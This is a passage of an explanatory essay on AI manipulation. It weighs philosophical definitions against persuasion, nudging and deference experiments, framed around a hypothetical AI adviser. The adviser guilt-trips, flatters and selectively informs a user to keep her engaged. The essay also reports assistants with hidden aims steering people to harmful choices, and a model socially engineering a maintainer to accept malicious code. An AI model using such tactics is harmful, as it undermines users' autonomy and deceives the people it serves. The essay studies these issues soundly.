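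Supporters of the trickery account disagree about whose standards apply. Some say the influencer must regard the belief or emotion it induces as faulty, while others say the belief or emotion must actually be faulty. Suppose the adviser's training data made a lopsided picture of Lisbon look balanced to it. Giving Noor that picture could count as manipulation only under the second standard. Barnhill adds that the faulty state is typically not in the person's interest, so an undeserved compliment that gets a nervous candidate through an interview may not be manipulation.

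Nagging is harder to explain as trickery, because someone who gives in to the tenth notification may have no false beliefs. She may be right that giving in will make the notifications stop. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) described a kind of manipulation that works by pressure. In their example, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it and could refuse, but that would be awkward, so he takes it to stay on good terms.

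Noor's adviser puts her in a similar position when it pleads with her to stay. The facts and the flattery put little pressure on her, so a definition based on pressure alone would leave them out. Most supporters of the pressure view claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation, though even that may be too broad. A friend who says she would be hurt if you missed her wedding makes it harder to refuse, but she may be telling you something you ought to consider.

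### Interference with reasons, and combined views

Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Massimo Renzo describes it as intentionally interfering with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. On his view, the manipulator uses the person's reasoning against her rather than bypassing it. His definition covers the facts, the flattery and the plea even when they are used openly.

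The pension box is less clear. Noor has good reason to save, but she saves because someone left a box ticked. If the adviser was counting on her inertia, she has arguably done the right thing for the wrong reason, or for no reason. A more general difficulty is that "reasons" could mean a person's real interests, her interests as she sees them, or what morality requires. If Noor would be worse off without the adviser, its plea pushes her towards something she has a self-interested reason to do, even though the guilt is unfounded.

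Disjunctive definitions cover more than one form of manipulation. Joel Rudinow (1978) defined it as influencing someone by deceiving her or by playing on a supposed weakness. This includes both Iago's deception and a teenager's nagging for a phone, but it doesn't explain what they have in common. Noggle (2025) suggested that both trickery and pressure cause mistakes, trickery by producing a faulty state of mind and pressure by producing *akrasia*, acting against one's own better judgement. Pressure probably doesn't always work this way, since the patient in the doctor's office might reasonably judge that good relations are worth taking a pill for. Shlomo Cohen (2025) thinks no definition will work, and treats influences as more or less manipulative depending on how closely they resemble the clearest examples.

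The table applies these definitions to the four cases, assuming for now that the adviser can intend things.

| Definition | One-sided facts | Tuned flattery | Guilt-laden plea | Default for her good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses reason entirely | No | No | No | Yes, if she never considers the box |
| Any non-rational influence | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden influence | Yes, if she thinks the sample fair | Yes, until she notices | No | Plausibly |
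| Trickery | Yes | Yes, if undeserved | Yes, if her leaving harms nobody | No |
| Pressure | No | No | Yes | No |
| Interference with reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguably |
| Trickery or pressure | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, unless inertia counts as a weakness |

Barnhill has argued that, for many practical purposes, identifying the feature of an influence that people object to matters more than agreeing on a definition of manipulation. This is good advice for AI, because different features need different remedies. Dowding and Oprea propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. If Noor were told how the adviser chose its forty facts, the facts would lose much of their power. But she would learn nothing new from being told that the plea is meant to keep her from leaving.

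### Manipulation without a manipulator

Many of these definitions require an intent to influence the target, but perhaps nobody intended the plea. Suppose the company trained the adviser by rewarding it whenever users stayed. Plaintive replies kept more users, so training made them more common, though the designers never asked for guilt trips. Philosophers dispute whether a language model has intentions. If manipulation requires intent, then perhaps nobody manipulated Noor, although an employee who typed the same words to make her stay would have.

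A strict requirement that manipulation be intentional is hard to defend even for people. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to aim to get someone to do what you want while being reckless about how you do it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Manne thinks Joan is manipulating them even though she has no conscious intention to do so.

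Klenk's own definition does not require an intention to mislead. He first described manipulation as careless influence, in which the influencer disregards whether the method reveals reasons to the target. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he renamed this the "indifference view", because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan meticulously. On this view, influence is manipulative when the aim of revealing reasons does not explain the choice of method. That aim does not explain the adviser's plea, which became common because it kept users from leaving.

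The same reasoning might count too much as manipulation. Suppose an adviser gives Noor a sound argument only because sound arguments get high ratings. The adviser wasn't aiming to reveal reasons, so the argument seems to count as manipulation even though Noor can inspect and reject it. A defender could reply that if a system succeeds only when its arguments are sound, its function is, in effect, to reveal reasons. But real ratings also reward arguments that only seem sound, so this reply will seldom fully apply.

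Cheong (2024), in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, leaves intent out of the definition. Cheong defines AI manipulation as subtle and covert influence on a user's thoughts, decisions or beliefs, without the user's full awareness. The reason for omitting intent is that data suppliers, developers and operators all shape what an AI produces, so a manipulative effect may not result from any one party's decision. The definition also covers influence that builds up slowly over many conversations. But hardly anyone is fully aware of how a teacher or a book affects her, so a good AI language tutor might count as manipulative. And because the definition still requires the influence to be covert, it seems to leave out pleas that openly use guilt.

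Carroll and colleagues distinguish four features that a definition of manipulation might include (incentives, intent, covertness and harm), but they do not settle on a definition. A system has an incentive to change a person if some causal path leads from its actions, through her state of mind, to its reward. For the adviser, the path runs from the plea to Noor's guilt, to her staying, to the reward. A system with an incentive may still not act on it, since it may never have discovered the tactic in training.

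They therefore say a system has "intent" if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect an objective, without implying that it has an inner life. One possible test, adapted from earlier work on identifying agents, is to change what the tactic achieves. If guilt no longer kept users from leaving and the adviser switched to flattery, that would suggest that it was systematically pursuing influence. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent. But if the definition left intent out, a system that used a harmful covert tactic once, while trying actions at random, would count as a manipulator.

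A definition can also focus on a model's outputs. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) calls an output manipulative if it is likely to change what people think or do by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. An auditor could apply this definition to a transcript without first deciding whether the model had any intentions.

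A definition of manipulation that doesn't depend on intent is more useful for judging Noor's freedom, because an accidental rewriting of her values would leave her no freer than a deliberate one. Intent still helps predict what a system will do next. Jones and Bergen distinguish a model that misleads people incidentally from one that does so selectively, when its rewards or instructions favour it. The selective model is more likely to mislead people again under those conditions.

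### Nudges

The ticked pension box is a nudge, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term for a change in how a choice is presented that steers people without removing any options. Other examples include placing healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria and telling a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate.

Defenders of nudging often say that some framing is unavoidable. A checkbox has to start out either ticked or unticked, and a surgeon who gives both the survival and death rates must give one of them first, so they may as well choose the option that helps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with a story about a crowded subway car. Jones, on his way to a job interview, is bound to bump into other passengers, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, people will always be subject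 to some accidental influences, but this doesn't justify deliberately exploiting those influences.

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, also questions how unavoidable nudges are. A form can require people to choose, with no default at all. People often choose much the same way however the options are worded, and some biases shrink with experience. Koralus cites an analysis that, after correcting for publication bias (journals' tendency to favour positive results), found no evidence that nudges work. He grants, though, that nobody has time to make every choice from scratch, so some defaults have to stay.

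Susser and colleagues judge whether a nudge is manipulative by whether it is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or helps to correct one. They think nutrition labels are not manipulative but the cafeteria arrangement plausibly is, though a greater benefit might justify it. Noor's pension box falls somewhere between the two. She can see it, but it works because people tend to leave boxes as they find them.

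Koralus's main argument is about AI systems nudging millions of people in most of their decisions. It doesn't depend on any single nudge being harmful. Suppose Noor's adviser also sets sensible defaults for her diet, reading and friendships, and does the same for all its other users.

Personalised nudging makes an AI less accountable. Everyone can see the same warning label on a bottle and argue about it, but followers who each get different nudges have no shared experience to discuss. A general notice that the AI may contain nudges would help about as little as a cookie banner does. Sunstein himself holds that nudges by public officials should be transparent, and Koralus argues that personalised nudging conflicts with this condition.

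The argument also depends on what people learn from making their own decisions. Koralus compares this to science and markets, where many people try different things, respond to the results and correct one another's errors. A nudge relies on a model of what is good for people and how the world works. If the same model shapes millions of choices, fewer people will try the options it rules out, and fewer will find out if it is wrong. Koralus suggests that old company pensions, which required little thought from employees, probably left people less able to cope when the system changed. A default that puts everyone into index funds could have the same effect if those funds later became a bad investment.

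Finally, people partly discover what they value by making choices. An adviser that frames most of Noor's decisions may shape the standards she uses to judge them, including those she uses to decide whether to keep the adviser. Even if every nudge leaves her better off, her judgements could end up less her own.

Koralus supports this argument with examples and analogies but does not measure what followers lose. The argument is most convincing when one provider sets the criteria for many people and many areas of life. It is weaker if Noor has told the adviser to increase her savings and reviews the results every year, because the ticked box then implements her own decision and she can still learn whether it was a good one.

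### Free will or only autonomy?

Flattery, like deception, usually leaves Noor able to change her mind for good reasons, so on Fischer and Ravizza's account she keeps her free will.

Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation undermines even autonomy. A manipulator normally relies on the target to make her own choice, and Buss argues that an autonomous person need not object to all manipulation, since courtship involves a good deal of it. *Autonomy and online manipulation* also holds that a person can be fully autonomous while someone manipulates her. So showing that a technology is manipulative doesn't show that it reduces autonomy. Researchers would have to test for that separately.

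Susser and colleagues reply, in effect, that autonomy requires more than making a choice. Manipulation can lead people towards ends they have not chosen, or make them act for reasons that are not authentically theirs. They think manipulation harms people even when it helps them reach their own goals, because it affects how they decide. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (2025) similarly argues that social media algorithms encourage users to act for reasons isolated from their wider commitments.

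This is the better view of the flattery and the one-sided facts, which leave Noor acting on reasons that are not fully her own. But the damage may be small or temporary, and manipulation sometimes supports a person's autonomy overall. For example, a friend might use guilt to keep a woman from going back to an abusive partner she has firmly decided to leave.

De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, identify a family of views on which being subject to another agent's will significantly affects a person's freedom and responsibility. On such a view, Noor could be less free simply because the adviser engineered her choice. But if the plea emerged from training without anyone intending it, she may not be subject to another agent's will. The view then faces the same difficulty as in Pereboom's case of a machine that forms by chance, since she would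 be freer only because nobody meant to influence her.

A better argument starts from Wilson's ability to act on reasons. When she takes the drink, she knows every reason not to. If Adams has stirred up a craving that no reason could have overcome, Wilson has lost control of that act, whatever anyone intended. Klenk says in passing that manipulated behaviour is "less free", though not necessarily less an exercise of agency, and leaves defending this claim for later work. The claim is most plausible where manipulation exploits a weakness the person cannot control. Most people could read the adviser's plea, feel a little guilty and close the account. A lonely follower who gets the same plea every time she tries to leave may be closer to Wilson's position.

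## How far AI systems change beliefs and actions

How hard it is to resist an AI's influence is partly an empirical question, which researchers have begun to answer with large randomised experiments. In most of these, researchers randomly assign each participant to talk with either an AI instructed to persuade them or one that chats about something neutral. They then compare the two groups' average opinions, or the share of people in each group who go on to do something. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a gap too large to be luck shows the effect of the persuasion.

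### Changing opinions

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. On average, the models moved people 9.4 points towards the side they argued for. Talking with GPT-4o had 41% more effect than reading 200 words by the same model, and talking with GPT-4.5 had 52% more.

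Tailoring the argument to the person made little difference. The team gave some models a participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions also nine facts such as age and party. This increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. An AI that a follower consulted every day for years would know far more about them, and the result doesn't show how much that might add.

Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, more than twice the roughly 1.6 points that the team estimated a model would gain from being built with ten times the computing power. The team also trained a second model to predict which reply would be most persuasive. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9,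 roughly level with a much larger commercial one. An AI that tests briefings on its followers and keeps the ones that work uses a slower version of this method.

The most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that psychologists have recommended, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out their experiences, did worse than that simple instruction. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

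However, an automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, judged only 81% of the claims accurate. When the team told the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they started out opposed. They also estimated that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

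False claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but did not persuade people significantly better. The inaccuracies probably arose because a model that has to produce many claims quickly will run short of true ones.

*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), published in *Nature*, reports similar experiments during national election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants talked with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. In the American experiment, an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opponents shifted by about 10 points. These effects were larger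 than those of traditional video advertisements, and much of the persuasion again came from facts and evidence, according to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. The American figures may be smaller because most people already had firm views of both candidates. In all three countries the researchers measured what people said about candidates and voting, and could not observe their ballots.

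### Competing with expert persuaders

A ten-point shift is hard to interpret without knowing what a skilled person could achieve in the same conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, in which they tried to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included the winners of a persuasion tournament, debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions, and canvassers from a fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win up to £1,000.

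| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among people who began on the opposite side, the AI won over 48%, while the different groups of human persuaders won over 24% to 34%.

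To try to close the gap, the researchers invited 43 of the debaters back and gave them a tool for practising against the AI, reviewing their old conversations and seeing what the AI would have written at any point. After eight hours with the tool, the debaters made about 50% more claims, but their persuasiveness did not improve significantly, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points. In a separate condition, the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters had written 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the AI did as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

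This is better evidence for information density than the *Science* study, because here the researchers deliberately changed how much the AI could say. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its effect fell too. Participants also found the slower AI less enjoyable and less understanding, so the number of claims wasn't the only thing that changed. But their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell almost twice as far.

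In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. A conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, while a conversation with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

However, the conditions favored the AI. Canvassers could not use their voices or faces, nobody could paste in prepared text, and humans could not type while waiting for a reply. The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, so the AI's lead might not hold against someone's sister or doctor.

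### From opinions to actions

People govern their lives by acting on their judgements as well as forming them, and an influence can change their actions without first changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether AI could influence actions with 14,779 British adults in two studies. An AI tried to persuade each participant to sign one of several real petitions, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the treatment of pigs, without revealing that this was its purpose. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on the petition's website and agree to receive updates. Compared with a neutral conversation, persuasion raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. The second study used different models and instructions and some different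 petitions, so the larger effect does not show that AI had become more persuasive.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 versions in the first study, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across eight strategies in the second it was 0.18, which with so few strategies is indistinguishable from zero. (These correlations compare versions of the AI. They do not show that a person who changed her mind was no likelier to sign.)

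Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but in the second study it was the least effective way to get signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of increasingly specific commitments raised it by 20.6. An AI free to combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Other kinds of facts may work better, since the AI in the charity experiment was told to explain what a donation would achieve.

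Persuasion changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but it produced signatures mostly among people who already supported it. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to political scientists' distinction between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters. The pattern held in a check for whether supporters simply had no room left on the scale to become more favourable.

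It is probably easier for an AI to get followers to act than to convert strangers. The petition results support this only indirectly, because sympathy for a cause is not the same as trust in an AI. If Noor already leans towards Lisbon, her adviser could ask which day she will resign, draft the letter and get her to promise to send it, all without a better argument for going. Her opinion of the move might not change at all, so measuring only her opinion could miss the adviser's influence. The effect on her autonomy depends on whether she had already decided. If she had decided to go and kept putting it off, the adviser would be helping her act on her own judgement, but if she was still thinking about her father, the promise could end her deliberation early.

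The petition and charity experiments asked people to help somebody else, whereas *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) tested assistants that appeared to be helping the participant. It assigned 233 people to a neutral assistant, one with a hidden aim of steering them towards a choice that was bad for them, or one with both that aim and a set of psychological tactics. In financial scenarios, such as choosing a product, 62% of people with the assistant that had only the hidden aim moved towards harmful options, compared with 36% of those with the neutral one. In emotional scenarios the figures were 42% and 13%. The explicit tactics added nothing, which suggests that a capable model with a bad aim can find ways to pursue it without being given tactics. The sample was small, and because the choices were hypothetical, people may have taken less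 care than they would with their own savings.

### How many people an average effect moves

Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* that the share of people signing rose 19.7 points, from about 21% to about 40%. Saying that it "nearly doubled" is fair, but can suggest that the AI moved most of the people it talked to.

Out of every 1,000 people, 210 would sign without the persuasive conversation and 400 would sign with it. If the AI puts nobody off, 210 people would sign either way, 190 would sign only because of the conversation, and 600 would not sign either way. In that case, the conversation changes what 19% of all the people do, and persuades about one in four of the 790 who would not otherwise have signed.

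But the AI may have put some people off. If *d* people who would have signed refused because the conversation annoyed them, then 190 + *d* others must have signed because of it to reach the same total of 400. *d* could be anything from 0 to 210, so the AI could have changed the actions of as few as 190 people or as many as 610 (400 moved to sign and 210 moved to refuse). The true number is probably nearer the lower end, since few people are likely to abandon a cause because an AI recommended it, but the averages alone are not enough to confirm this.

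The results also cannot show which people changed, because each participant had only one of the two conversations and nobody can observe what she would have done after the other. At least 190 of the 400 who signed did so because of the AI, but all of them might sincerely say that they simply agreed with the petition.

Average changes in opinion are similarly ambiguous. A ten-point average could mean that everyone moved ten points, or that one person in five moved fifty and the rest did not move. The second would be far more worrying if those who moved were the loneliest or the most trusting. In the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues found the AI's lead over humans in nearly all of 49 subgroups, defined by factors such as demographics and politics. One obvious group is therefore unlikely to account for the result, but a small minority that no questionnaire identified still could.

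### What an average can show about free will

The size of an average effect is a poor guide to whether anyone's free will was at risk. If a doctor showed 1,000 smokers scans of their own lungs and 190 quit who otherwise would not have, the effect would be as large as the one the petition study found. None of the smokers would have lost their free will, because they would have learned something important and acted on it. If an AI gave three people in 1,000 a compulsion they could not resist, the average would hardly change, but those three would have lost control of what they did.

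The 600 people who did not sign show that most people could resist the conversation, but some of the 190 who signed may have been unable to. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, we would need to know whether the process that led a person to sign would have led her to refuse if she had had good reason to. The petition study did not test this, though it is hard to believe that someone who typed in her email address after seven minutes of chat would have done so however strong the case against signing.

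An experimenter could better test whether people respond to the quality of reasons by varying only that quality. One group might hear sound arguments, and another might hear equally fluent arguments with a serious flaw. If both groups changed their views by the same amount, they would be responding to something other than the quality of the reasons.

In the debater study, accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. How often a persuader was wrong was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as closely linked as accurate ones to a feeling of having learned a lot. As when the adviser misled Noor about her sister, this casts more doubt on the participants' autonomy than on their free will, since they may have reasoned well from claims they could not check in fifteen minutes.

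How serious this is depends on why more claims are more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations that their data cannot separate. Each claim may add a little weight, as it should when someone weighs evidence. A longer list may also be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener, and being persuaded that way isn't irrational either. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without examining them. Followers who do this are vulnerable to any system that can write quickly, and a wrong conclusion would look as well supported to them as a right one.

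Researchers could also put Dowding and Oprea's disclosure test into practice by repeating the petition experiment, telling half the participants the AI's aim and strategy, and checking whether they signed less often than the rest. Telling people only that an AI wrote a message is a weaker test, and the research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

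### Whether the effects survive outside the laboratory

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that AI can persuade but doubts that this will matter as much as many people fear. He thinks that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

The experiments avoided the first difficulty by paying people to take part, which campaigns usually cannot do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that when one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which amounts to 170 to 340 of every 100,000 voters texted. Simon also cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people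 is included, a moderate saving on the $100 that traditional methods cost.

Tadepalli adds that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and seeing an AI-generated advertisement is different from talking with an AI. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also gives more weight to the lack of visible real-world effects than to the experiments, and puts AI's overall persuasive ability between that of a typical person and a typical professional.

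The argument about attention is convincing for strangers but much less so for followers. Noor opens her adviser every morning, and nobody has to pay her to read what it writes. Some other people cannot easily ignore an AI either. Open-source maintainers, for example, read contributions from strangers as part of their job. The AI Security Institute describes an incident in which a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge used social engineering on a maintainer to try to get malicious code accepted.

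Laboratory tests may also underestimate what AI can do. Linch describes an unauthorised experiment on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Researchers from Zurich ran accounts there using GPT-4o, some under invented identities, such as a rape victim. The accounts appear to have outperformed 98% of the forum's users. In OpenAI's own test, paid raters had put the same model's arguments at about the 78th percentile. The two tests measured different things, so the gap between their results is not a reliable measure of any underestimate. Few ethics boards would approve an experiment that properly measured the effect of lies like these invented identities.

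The actions in these studies also required little effort or money. Signing a petition takes a minute, and the donors gave pennies from a bonus they had just received. Linch thinks the fundraising study overstates its results for this reason, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that more demanding behaviour needs separate study. It would be unreasonable to infer from 21 pence that an AI could get someone to emigrate. But many consequential actions, including voting and sharing a post, take little effort, and large decisions are often made up of small ones. Noor could send an application, accept an interview and give notice on her flat without any one step feeling like the decision to leave her father.

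Participants in most of these experiments heard one side for about ten minutes, but people ordinarily hear many sides. Noor will also hear her sister's opinion of Lisbon, and a voter may hear from both campaigns' chatbots. Rival persuaders should cancel some of each other's effect, though the election experiments still found an effect while real campaigns were under way. Competition also protects a follower less if she asks the same adviser what to think of everyone else's advice. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides of a dispute rent their persuaders from one company, that company could sway the outcome by deciding which positions its models will argue for.

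Finally, the effects fade. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Participants in the debater study were contacted again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When people in the charity experiment received another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

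A conversation whose effect fades to 1.9 points has not taken control of anyone's mind. But the results of an action can outlast the opinion that led to it, and Noor would still be in Lisbon after the adviser's arguments had stopped persuading her. She would also have kept talking to the adviser. If each conversation renewed the effect of the last one, fading would do little to protect her, but if she grew used to the adviser's arguments, they might stop working altogether. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the questions that researchers still need to test.

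## Taking an AI's judgement as one's own

After consulting an AI adviser every day for years, Noor may do whatever it recommends without needing to be persuaded. This is deference, or adopting another's judgement instead of forming one's own. Patients defer when they take a tablet because a doctor prescribed it, without knowing what it does.

Persuasion, unlike deference, gives people reasons they can keep using without the persuader. Suppose the adviser announces that it no longer recommends Lisbon, although everything it told Noor about salaries, rents and home care is still correct. If it persuaded her, she still has those facts and might go anyway, but if she was deferring to it, she has lost her reason for going. Many cases are mixed, since people often find an argument convincing partly because someone they trust made it.

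### Advice chosen by coin flip

The best evidence on deference to AI comes from *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial published in October 2026 by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin. They work at or with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what caused what, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative that had offered its members an advisory service. Each analyst worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it.

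In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) describes the task's five decisions, each of which had two defensible options. Analysts could measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs. They could adjust for differences between farms or compare how much farms changed over time. They could assess the service for the whole membership or only for the farms that enrolled. They could weight all farms equally or give big producers more weight. The fifth decision was what to recommend.

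A separate coin flip for each analyst and decision determined which option the agent would favour. The agent was instructed to argue honestly for that option, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips or the instruction.

The coin was unrelated to the merits of the options or the analysts' own views, so analysts who ignored the agent would have matched its preference about 50% of the time. On the four decisions about method, they matched it 86% of the time. Suppose that, out of 100 such decisions, 72 would go whichever way the agent leaned and the other 28 would come out the same regardless. The agent would match half of those 28 by chance, giving 72 + 14 = 86 matches. If some analysts reacted against the agent, it must have swayed more than 72 decisions to reach the same total. The coin therefore determined nearly three-quarters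 of the decisions, a much larger effect than persuasion had on petition-signing.

Most of the analysts probably had no opinion to give up. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, notes that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. But even analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

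The agent had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation. Its preference shifted the chance that an analyst would recommend a given policy by 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). If the agent had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, and researchers conventionally want this figure below 5%. A trial of 50 people can easily miss a real effect of this size. The agent may also have influenced the recommendation through the earlier steps. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations using only which methods the coin had favoured. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

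Afterwards, the analysts could recall most of what they had decided, and over half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. This resembles an experiment described by The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, in which researchers showed estate agents and students properties with altered asking prices. The prices swayed both groups' valuations equally, but the estate agents largely denied being influenced, while the students admitted it.

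The 15% figure is weaker evidence of self-deception than it looks. People who have to justify a statistical method usually give statistical reasons, and a student who repeats a good argument from a lecture may not mention the lecturer. But the figure does show that an analyst's written justification is a poor guide to how much the AI contributed.

The trial also does not show how many analysts were deferring. The agent's preference and its arguments always changed together, so an analyst who was convinced by the arguments would look the same as one who simply adopted the agent's preference. An experimenter could separate the two by having one agent state a preference without arguing for it, and another present one side's arguments without stating a preference.

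The trial used a single task with artificial data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject, and almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The team registered its plan for analysing the results only after the first 17 participants had started. The most important limitation is that both options were always defensible, so the analysts risked little by following the agent. The result does not show that they would have followed it into a serious mistake.

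Most agents have no hidden instruction to take sides, but they still have preferences. Without such an instruction, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick.

### Why people argue less with an AI

People may go along with an AI partly because they see no point in arguing with it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to another participant, and others to a chatbot. In both groups, a language model wrote the replies and always argued against the participant's initial position. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

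In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people. Many said it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that people don't bother to defend their views against something they can't persuade, and that this leaves them more open to its position.

If this is right, people lose something when they replace a human adviser with an AI that gives identical advice. Noor would probably argue with her sister about Lisbon, which would make her work out why she wanted to stay. If the AI made the same point, she might let it go unanswered, and then she wouldn't have tested her own view, even though nobody had stopped her from objecting.

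The effect may not hold for every topic. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports that talking with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by about as much whether they thought it was a machine or a person. Arguing back may matter less in conversations about evidence than in conversations about taste. That would complicate Noor's case, because her decision depends on how much she values her work and her father as well as on facts.

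### When deferring serves a person's own reasons

In *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued that autonomous people may do what someone else tells them, but never simply because they were told to. On this view, all deference is a failure of autonomy. But people who refused to rely on doctors, pilots or accountants would be worse at getting what they want, and it is odd to say that they would govern themselves better.

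Joseph Raz gave an influential alternative in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He held that an authority should serve the reasons that already apply to people, and that it is normally legitimate if following it makes them more likely to act on those reasons than trying to follow them directly would. Raz was writing mainly about law and government, but the same test works for advice.

Raz also held that a legitimate authority's instruction replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons, rather than adding one more reason to weigh. There is a simple argument for deferring like this, even though doing so sounds like an abdication. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions about jobs, the adviser is right 80% of the time and Noor 65%, and that their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 questions, both will be right on 52 and both will be wrong on 7. The adviser alone will be right on 28, and Noor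 alone on 13.

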